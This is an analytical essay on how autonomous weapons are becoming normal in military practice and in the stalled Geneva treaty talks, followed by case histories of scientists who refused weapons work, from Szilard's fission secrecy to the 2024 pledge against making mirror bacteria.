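The norm has done much less to restrain governments that wanted to use gas and did not expect serious punishment. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* is about how the convention's other members can respond to the latest breaches. So far they have mostly published findings, imposed sanctions and voted against Russia. The ban may weaken first on tear gas, because it rarely kills by itself and police forces everywhere use it. An officer who has watched drones drop it for years might reasonably conclude that the ban applies only to deadlier chemicals.

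## Observation of current practice: how autonomous weapons are becoming normal

Armies that use tear gas in Ukraine are breaking a treaty, but no treaty forbids autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. Armies are therefore deciding for themselves, mostly in secret, how much to leave to the machine. Some scholars argue that armies are already setting the rules through these everyday decisions.

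### How a routine becomes a rule

Most research on norms focuses on public argument, where campaigners persuade governments and governments write treaties. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that norms also grow out of what people repeatedly do at work. They distinguish fundamental norms, about what is morally right, from procedural norms, about what is suitable for getting a job done. An army's procedural norms include efficiency, obedience to orders and survival.

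The process they describe starts with design. Engineers build a weapon that can do part of a task by itself, such as identifying aircraft on a radar. Officers write procedures and train crews around that design. The crews learn what a competent operator does, which might mean trusting the machine unless something looks obviously wrong. As more units and countries adopt similar weapons, the habit spreads and becomes a procedural norm. By the time diplomats ask how much human control is enough, armies have already settled on an answer in practice, and it may involve much less control than the public would have accepted if asked.

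The changes are easy to miss because each one is small. Many weapons have several modes, so making them more autonomous may take only a software update. Bode and Huelss cite the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun used on the border with North Korea. It has heat and motion sensors and can fire automatically, but outsiders don't know how easily its operators could let it fire on its own.

Bode and Huelss also point to American drone strikes. Supporters defended the strikes as precise and safe for American troops, and in a 2013 poll 75% of American voters approved of them. Bode and Huelss think military efficiency had become a source of public legitimacy. They may be right, but one poll can't show that using drones changed anyone's mind, since voters may have approved from the start.

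### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Air defences are a better place to look for this process because armies have been automating them for decades. These systems detect and track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down, and at least 89 armed forces have them. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and studied accidents involving four. (This is Tom Watts, not the Watts who proposed criteria for which weapons can be regulated.)

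In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis computer correctly showed it climbing. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. Iran's investigators said the crew had not realigned its radar after moving it, and had fired without permission.

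Bode and Watts conclude that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. Operators may have little to do for hours and then have to judge very quickly a process they have barely been following. Bode says in an interview with Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that they sometimes have as little as ten seconds. Bode and Watts think real control requires operators to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the machine's output. They call human control without these conditions "meaningless", even if a human presses the button.

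Bode and Watts also infer that a norm has emerged, a tacit acceptance that humans may play a smaller part in decisions to fire. They infer this because experts knew about these problems and armies changed some of their procedures, but there was no fundamental rethink of whether to keep adding automation.

Bode and Huelss repeated the argument in a 2022 book that discusses five accidents. Jason Highley, a US Navy commander, reviewed it for Air University Press in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. He objects that human failure was at the root of all five accidents, so they provide little evidence about autonomy, and that more automation might have prevented some of them. He adds that Aegis does only what humans tell it to do, and that its crew can leave automatic mode at any time. He also accuses Bode and Huelss of ignoring the "much more numerous successes".

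Highley is right that the accidents alone can't show whether automation made things worse. Five failures in fifty engagements would be alarming, but five in five thousand might be better than unaided crews could manage. His point about human failure is also strong for the *Vincennes*, where the crew made a mistake even though the computer was right, but weaker for the Tornado, where the crew believed incorrect computer output.

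A weapon's successes don't show that its operators were in control. Suppose a machine identifies 99 targets out of 100 correctly. An operator who approves everything without looking will be right 99 times, and one who checks carefully and catches the mistake will be right 100 times. Their records differ only where the machine was wrong. To judge human control, researchers would need to know how often the machine made mistakes and how often the operator caught those mistakes.

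The inference about a norm is less secure than the one about control. Armies may have kept automating air defences because they saw no other way to stop a fast missile, not because they stopped caring about human judgement. Air defences are also a limited precedent for weapons that hunt people on the ground, where targets are harder to identify. Highley's defence of Aegis is similarly hard to extend to the newest drones. He says that Aegis's operators can find out exactly why it acted as it did, and contrasts it with the "black box" of machine learning, which those drones depend on to recognise their targets.

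### What armies are using in Ukraine and elsewhere

News reports often call a weapon autonomous when software only helps its operator. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) distinguishes a system that helps a human find targets from one that selects and attacks them without further approval.

The best-documented autonomous function in Ukraine is "last-mile" guidance for small drones that a pilot flies by video. Ukrainian troops use software that locks on to a target and flies the drone the last few hundred metres without the pilot, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Russia and Ukraine have both been developing this machine vision since at least mid-2023. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that Ukraine wanted it because Russian jamming was cutting the radio link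 before drones reached their targets. A human still picks the target, so these drones are not fully autonomous weapons, but a pilot who has lost the link can't call off the attack.

Estimates of how well last-mile guidance works vary by source. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes the software, told The Kyiv Independent that in one brigade's preliminary results the software had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 20% to 80%. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian firms sell such software ready to fit on different drones. CSIS researchers found a similar increase, from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. These figures may not independently confirm the company's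 claim, because CSIS also relied on interviews, some of them with manufacturers.

Vitaliy Goncharuk, who used to chair Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting often failed in unusual situations, and that Russia did far better by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed.

The evidence that drones have chosen their own human targets is much weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report that a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a battlefield test from two years earlier, in which operators sent ten drones towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules now prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Two months later, Small Wars Journal's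 *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still described the event as unconfirmed. The manufacturer gains publicity from the story, but it also admits to something many governments want to ban.

Ukraine accuses Russia of going further and letting AI choose the final target. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined this wreck and others, and believe they can prove the accusation, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. Investigators can learn a good deal from a drone's hardware and software, but these investigators are not independent, since they work for Russia's enemy. It is also hard to tell from a wreck whether the autonomous mode was switched on.

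Most people close to the fighting say that drones are not yet fully autonomous. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press, for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that no drone yet navigated, found, chose and struck targets entirely by itself, though drones that could do one of these things were increasingly common. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that even activists who want a ban say armies have used independently attacking drones only in select instances.

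Elsewhere, armies mostly use AI to suggest targets to humans. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* cites Israel's Lavender and Habsora systems, which speed up target selection, and a British "Digital Targeting Web" now in development. A co-author of Britain's defence review told a parliamentary committee that he preferred the name "digital kill web". Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* describes an exercise in Estonia in which British troops used software to identify targets, then passed them on for legal review and an estimate of civilian harm. If Bode and Huelss are right, exercises like this matter because they teach soldiers which checks belong in the routine. Soldiers who always train with a legal review will probably notice when somebody leaves it out.

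### The military case and the case against

Commanders want autonomy because radio links fail and humans are slow. An autonomous drone can keep flying through jamming if it needs no link, and more units can use it if it needs no skilled pilot. CSIS found that one or two drones with last-mile guidance were often enough for a target that had previously taken eight or nine. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $50 to $100, so an army short of pilots and drones has good reason to buy it.

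Jamming is a good reason to use last-mile guidance, but it can also lead an army towards full autonomy. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour arrives in about 11 seconds, and the target its pilot chose is probably still there. If the link is cut 10 kilometres out, the flight takes six minutes, and a vehicle may have driven off. The drone must then give up or find another target by itself. As jammers reach further, armies will be tempted to let drones choose their own targets.

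Speed creates a similar temptation. Bode and Huelss expect pressure to remove humans from targeting once machines act so fast that waiting for a person becomes a disadvantage. If both sides have such machines, they face a prisoner's dilemma, since each may fear losing if it keeps a human in the decision.

Supporters also think autonomous weapons could be more humane, because a machine feels no fear, hatred or desire for revenge and may be more accurate than a tired soldier. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, the United States argued that appropriate use of autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians". This is plausible for some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise a warship. But Ukraine's hit rates don't support the claim, because they measure whether a drone reached its target, not whether the target was a soldier. At those rates, the same number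 of drones can also hit roughly five times as many targets, so civilian deaths could rise even if each attack became safer.

Critics doubt that software can apply the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the military gain from an attack against the expected civilian harm. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer, and the difference may depend on things that no camera can record. If a machine gets this wrong, it is unclear whether the programmer, the commander or nobody is to blame. Some critics also hold that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

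ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, and allowing others only against objects that are military by nature. Such a rule would probably still allow most missile defences. It would be much harder to apply to a drone that attacks trucks, because a truck may be carrying soldiers or civilian goods.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Bode and Huelss note that 22 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban by November 2017, but that none of the major developers did. In 2016, China said it supported a binding protocol like the one on lasers. Bode told Ruigrok that the prohibitions China later proposed were so narrow that they excluded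 much of what armies already do.

The United States has opposed a binding treaty under several presidents. In 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Breaking Defense (2023) described American fears that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in countries that obeyed it. The working paper of November 2026 added that non-binding rules are quicker to update, that existing law already covers these weapons, and that nobody has shown that they are inherently indiscriminate. It proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. Russia also argues that existing law is enough.

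A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting what its chair called "elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", in a session recorded by the United Nations (2026). On the last day of that session, 4 September, three diplomats told Le Poidevin that American and Russian opposition might prevent agreement. But the group adopted a report by consensus that day, its chair later told a meeting recorded by the United Nations.

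The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to launch negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the support at 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the same 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) puts the figure at about 100 and lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents.

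Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal weakened over the week.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", largely restating existing law |
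| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument with prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument whose legal status is undecided |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he had reason to be disappointed. But the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, also said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to the AFP report *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. This is a small step at best, since Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result, though Switzerland called it a significant step forward.

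Supporters of a treaty could also call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention, which takes a majority of its parties, or 65 states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). They could reach that majority if enough of the 98 were willing to vote for a conference. Or they could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did over land mines. Either way, they would probably get a treaty that the states most likely to use the weapons had not joined.

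### Whether practice is outrunning regulation

Practice has clearly moved faster than treaty-making. Diplomats have talked for twelve years without agreeing on a binding rule, while Ukraine and Russia took about three years to go from early work on machine vision to mass-producing cheap guidance modules. If the reports of drones choosing their own targets are right, it is too late for a pre-emptive ban. That isn't unusual, since governments also restricted land mines only after decades of use.

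No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. Some governments also have their own rules, which they can change without other countries' agreement. A Pentagon directive of 2012, for example, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although officials can waive some of its restrictions.

Ukraine's rule against fully autonomous targeting could become an informative case of restraint, because few armies have a stronger reason to break such a rule. At present Ukraine gives up little by obeying it. If the software still confuses targets, a sensible commander would keep a human operator even without the rule. The rule will be seriously tested when drones can choose targets reliably and Ukraine is still short of pilots.

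Opposition to autonomous weapons has not faded as people got used to them. Twenty-two states wanted a ban in 2017, and about 98 now support binding rules or are open to them. The comparison is rough, because binding rules could stop well short of a ban. The weapons are becoming normal among the armies that use them, and most of those armies belong to governments that do not object.

The American working paper is the best sign that the process Bode and Huelss describe is happening, because it uses existing practice to argue against new prohibitions. It cites "State practice in using autonomy in weapon systems" as evidence that such weapons can protect civilians. But the United States made this argument openly, at a conference where most governments disagreed with it. Existing practice has given opponents of a treaty a better argument, and the consensus rule has allowed them to block one without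 persuading the other governments.

Bode and her colleagues are now trying to use the same process to strengthen human control. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects advice from a project involving 47 specialists, including soldiers, lawyers and engineers. They recommend that designers show operators when a system is not working as planned, that trainers teach operators to treat AI as a tool, and that commanders avoid reducing human decisions to "a veto or nominal approval". An army could adopt all of this without waiting for a treaty, but its attacks would be slower, and an army that is losing drones to jamming may not want to accept that.

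## Case histories: scientists who refused weapons work

Armies can only use weapons that scientists and engineers have built, so opponents of a weapon have often hoped that its makers would refuse, and since 1939 some have refused. None of the refusals described here stopped a weapon that a government was determined to have, but a few may have slowed a rival or made a legislature less willing to pay.

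### How a refusal can work

Scientists can withhold a dangerous discovery or, if their employer needs skilled staff, their labour. Either may delay a project, which matters if the war ends or the government changes its mind in the meantime. A scientist who refuses in public also tells voters and politicians that someone who understands the weapon thinks it is wrong or won't work. This can matter even if the project has all the staff it needs.

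The usual objection to withholding labour is that someone else will do the work. How much a refusal sets back a project depends on the chance of finding a replacement, how long that takes and how good the replacement is. Suppose a physicist turns down a 36-month job on a weapon, and the laboratory has a 90% chance of replacing her after three months with someone who does 90% as much work. The expected work from the replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 33, or about 27 months of her work, so the project loses about 9 months. In a team of 22 equally useful people, that would delay the weapon by about two weeks.

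Now suppose she has rare skills. The chance of replacing her is 50%, the search takes a year, and the replacement does half as much work as she did. The expected work from the replacement falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 24, or 6 months' worth. The project loses 30 months of work, which delays a team of 22 by only about six weeks.

This arithmetic can understate the effect of refusing. If many people refuse together, replacements become scarcer. One person's refusal could also cause a much longer delay if nobody else would have had their idea for years. But a laboratory that loses its most scrupulous staff may replace them with people who raise fewer objections. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, is offered a job in chemical and biological warfare, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more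 zeal. Someone who cares only about consequences would tell George to take it. Williams thought this advice ignored George's integrity, since people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

| Refusal | Who refused | What they refused | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | A few physicists at first, later most of the American field | To publish results | A French team published in 1939, but American censorship worked from mid-1940 |
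| Rotblat, 1944 | 1 physicist | To go on building the atomic bomb | The United States tested it seven months later |
| Franck Report, 1945 | 7 scientists | To support a surprise attack on Japan | The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | 8 government advisers | To endorse an all-out programme | President Truman ordered work to go ahead three months later |
| Göttingen declaration, 1957 | 18 physicists | To work on nuclear weapons | West Germany never built its own |
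| Missile defence, 1985–86 | About 6,500 academics | To take research money | Congress gave the programme less than the president wanted |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | 38 scientists at first | To create the organism | Nobody is known to have made one |

### Keeping fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about atomic bombs in the 1930s, before anyone knew how to make one. A bomb needs a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. When physicists learned in January 1939 that neutrons could split uranium, Szilard tried to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Weart reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret*. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!", but later agreed to delay a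 paper if the majority wanted to.

Szilard's friends proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Leading British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also feared losing research money if someone else published first. In April 1939 they reported that each split atom released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments. This was much like the unilateralist's curse, since one team's decision to publish was enough to defeat everyone else's restraint.

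Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down without stopping the chain reaction. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. Szilard also got a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper, which the physicist had not realised described the easiest route to a bomb. That June two Californian physicists published a result that gave away part of the same route. Protests about this helped another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuade journal editors to send him sensitive papers before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government involvement.

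German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

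The case is good evidence that scientists can keep useful knowledge from a rival for a time, but not that they can keep a weapon from existing. Szilard wanted to deny the bomb to Germany, and in 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that it was feasible. Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes the lesson for AI that the philosopher Toby Ord draws from this. Ord expects the key ideas behind a powerful system to leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, leaving its developers little time to work on safety before rivals catch up.

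Keeping results secret was also hard on young scientists, who needed publications to build their reputations. Szilard proposed paying them compensation. The government committee he approached did almost nothing, and an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

### Dissent inside the atomic bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get the weapon first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that in March 1944 the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the Nuclear Museum, calls him the only scientist to leave the project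 for moral reasons.

Rotblat's motives may have been more mixed. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks he was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons for removing members who weren't British. Brown also notes that for some years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's bomb. This doesn't make his objection insincere, but he is a less pure example of refusal than the popular story suggests.

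Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had no measurable effect on the laboratory's work. The laboratory had thousands of staff and tested a bomb in July 1945. His departure also could not signal his objections to the public, because the head of intelligence forbade him to discuss his reasons. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he did not publish his own account until 1985.

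The reason Rotblat heard most often from scientists who stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. If he was right, the laboratory could easily have replaced a few more scientists had they left as he did.

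In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory continued their work but advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island first. It argued that a country that suddenly used such a weapon would struggle to persuade others to ban it. Even if a ban was hopeless, it argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead in the arms race that would follow. The scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

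The Franck Report came too late and probably never reached Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, for whom it was meant. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told James Franck that Stimson was out of town. A government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four senior physicists, Compton, Lawrence, Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, then considered the alternatives. In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The Franck Report was secret, so the public could not react to it. The episode shows how little private dissent can achieve when officials have already made up their minds and other experts support them.

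### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some American scientists called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon uses an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen, and designers can make it more powerful by adding more fuel. The General Advisory Committee, the government's nuclear advisers, met that October under Oppenheimer's chairmanship. In its report (1949), the committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even, but none of the eight members present would endorse an all-out effort.

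Six of the committee's members wanted the United States to promise never to build the hydrogen bomb. They called it a potential "weapon of genocide" and argued that if the Soviet Union built one, atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. Fermi and fellow physicist Isidor Rabi wanted to make the promise conditional on a similar Soviet one. They thought each side could probably detect the other's tests without inspectors, so neither could cheat for long. In the same report, the committee asked for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general.

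President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. Some scientists then refused to join the project, according to Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989). Edward Teller, the bomb's chief advocate, recalls in a Web of Stories interview that Fermi told him he hoped the bomb would fail and that he would not work on it. Fermi nevertheless did some work on it in the summer of 1950, when he helped the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam with calculations that exposed further problems in Teller's design.

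Refusals did not leave the project short of staff. Hans Bethe, a senior physicist, reports in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1982, written in 1954) that the theoretical division at Los Alamos grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. When he went there that April to defend the committee's view, he found the laboratory enthusiastic about the bomb and hostile to its critics. He blames the slow start on Teller's design, which did not work. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found one that did, and the United States tested it in November 1952. Bethe also denied that there was any delay when he testified at Oppenheimer's security hearing (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He had a motive to say this because he was defending colleagues accused of obstruction, but the staffing figures fit his account.

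Ulam came up with his part of the key idea for the hydrogen bomb while studying ordinary atomic bombs. A scientist in his position who refused only hydrogen bomb work might have contributed it anyway. The bomb's dependence on that idea therefore doesn't prove that one irreplaceable person could have stopped it by refusing.

The technical breakthrough also weakened the committee's opposition. Bethe writes that its members immediately accepted the new design and recommended spending more on it than Los Alamos had requested. He quotes testimony that they would never have opposed the bomb in 1949 if the new design had been proposed then. Their moral objections read as sincere, but they seem to have depended partly on the bomb looking impractical. Galison and Bernstein find similar reversals among leading scientists throughout the 1940s. Fermi, for example, supported work on the hydrogen bomb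 during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by 1947 and opposed it in 1949.

Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb project in the summer of 1950 hoping to prove that the bomb was impossible, which would have made both the United States and the Soviet Union safer. This was a sensible alternative to refusing, but by the time a workable design appeared, he had helped staff the laboratory that built the bomb.

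He still thought in 1954 that Fermi and Rabi's proposal had been worth trying. Historians have since learned that the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme began in 1949 or earlier, so American scientists could not have prevented the weapon just by refusing to work on it. An agreement might have prevented or delayed it, but only governments could make one, and Truman's did not try.

### The Göttingen eighteen

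In April 1957 Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, described battlefield nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. A week later eighteen of the country's leading nuclear physicists published a reply from Göttingen. They included Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. The group warned that a single battlefield weapon could destroy a small city, and said that none of them would take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons.

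The refusal deprived the government of little work, because it had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory and had no bomb project for the eighteen to leave. Their declaration mattered as a public signal. Adenauer first said they lacked the knowledge to judge the matter, but within days he invited several of them to talks. The declaration did not change his policy. His party won an outright majority that September, and the following March parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, though the United States kept control of the warheads.

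West Germany never built a bomb of its own. Its 1954 promise, American protection and pressure from allies explain this at least as well as the physicists' refusal does. But the declaration probably made a later German bomb project harder to imagine, because the government would have had to staff it without many of the country's most famous physicists.

### Refusing money for missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles popularly known as "Star Wars". Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge to refuse SDI research money. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics research departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The organisers told the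 Los Angeles Times that 57% of faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed (*Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*). Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* later put the total at nearly 7,000.

The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the programme's university branch had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only 10% of them. If that was right, the branch could have lost 90% of the proposals and still spent its whole budget, though the quality of the research might have suffered. The branch's chief scientist added that most signers worked in fields the programme did not need. He had a reason to play down the protest, but support for it was weaker among engineers. At Cornell, the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth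 to a quarter of his faculty had shown interest in contracts, Physics Today reported in 1985.

The organisers also wanted to influence politicians. In the text published by the American Physical Society, signers said they hoped "to persuade the public and Congress" not to support the programme. Their expertise was relevant because physicists and the public disagreed about whether the shield would work. In a telephone poll of 549 physicists, two-thirds thought it unlikely that the system could protect the whole population. In a national poll in November 1985, 58% of Americans thought a Star Wars system could work.

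Congress did restrain spending. It gave the programme $3.5 billion for the 1987 budget year instead of the $5.35 billion requested, Physics Today reported in January 1987. General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, had warned that even a $1 billion cut would postpone the decision on whether to build the system. He was trying to prevent the cut, so he may have exaggerated.

It is hard to credit the pledge with much of this. A year earlier, before the organisers announced their final count, Congress had already cut the request by about a quarter, from $4.17 billion to $3.1 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun* lists other reasons for doubt in 1986, including budget deficits and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It also reports that more than 1,600 scientists in government and industrial laboratories, some of them working on the programme, signed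 a letter asking the Senate to slow the programme's growth. These scientists did not refuse the work. Forty-eight senators were already seeking a cut, and two of them hosted the scientists' news conference. Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* attributes the later cuts partly to the programme's declining technical credibility. Scientists probably contributed to that decline through their studies and testimony as well as the pledge.

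### Not making mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently tried to stop a dangerous capability, the creation of mirror bacteria, before anyone has it. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins, for example, use left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. Immune systems recognise germs largely by their molecular shape, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria might not be able to attack it.

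In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror organism, built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They called on researchers not to try, and on funders not to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped. The scientists did not want to ban research on individual mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

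Refusing to do the work is more promising here than in the earlier cases because few laboratories have the necessary skills, replacements would be hard to find, and no government is known to be demanding the organism. Public refusal may also work better when scientists direct it at the few agencies that would have to fund the research. But the scientists are refusing to work on something that nobody can yet make and that has no proven use, so their restraint has not been tested much.

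The refusal to make mirror bacteria will become harder to sustain as the technology improves. If 10 laboratories could make one, and each independently had a 1% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be about 10%. With 200 laboratories it would be 87%. Scientists have also had to describe the danger publicly to warn about it, which might attract someone who wants a weapon. Szilard could keep his warnings mostly private because he was trying to persuade a few dozen physicists rather than funders and regulators around the world.

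### Whether scientists owe a democracy their work

Many people think that scientists in a democracy should not refuse defence work. They argue that voters choose a government to decide what the country needs, and that a rare skill gives experts no right to overrule it. Compton and colleagues took a similar view in 1945, writing that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems of atomic power. Weapons that other people build also protect those who refuse. And if only scientists in free countries can safely refuse, their refusal may help dictators.

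The last argument is a good reason not to refuse all weapons work, and few of these scientists refused all of it. Rotblat worked on the bomb for as long as he thought Germany might build one. In the 1986 poll, physicists opposed missile defence, but more approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber.

The argument from democracy is weaker when the government decides in secret. American voters had no say over the atomic bomb before Hiroshima, and the debate over the hydrogen bomb was largely secret until Truman announced his decision. Bethe thought the decision was too important for scientists to make, but that they had a duty to tell the president what it would mean. A weapon can also outlast the threat that justified it. Scientists who built the atomic bomb to deter Hitler saw the United States use it on Japan.

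Colleagues can object to a boycott even if they share its aims. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina was deeply concerned about missile defence but urged caution about restraining university research and pressuring other scientists. His worry applies most to students and junior staff, who may find it hard to disagree with a professor collecting signatures. Scientists who refuse weapons work can face pressure too. A senior Pentagon official told the Senate that he was not keen to fund researchers who spoke out against the department's aims, even for basic research.

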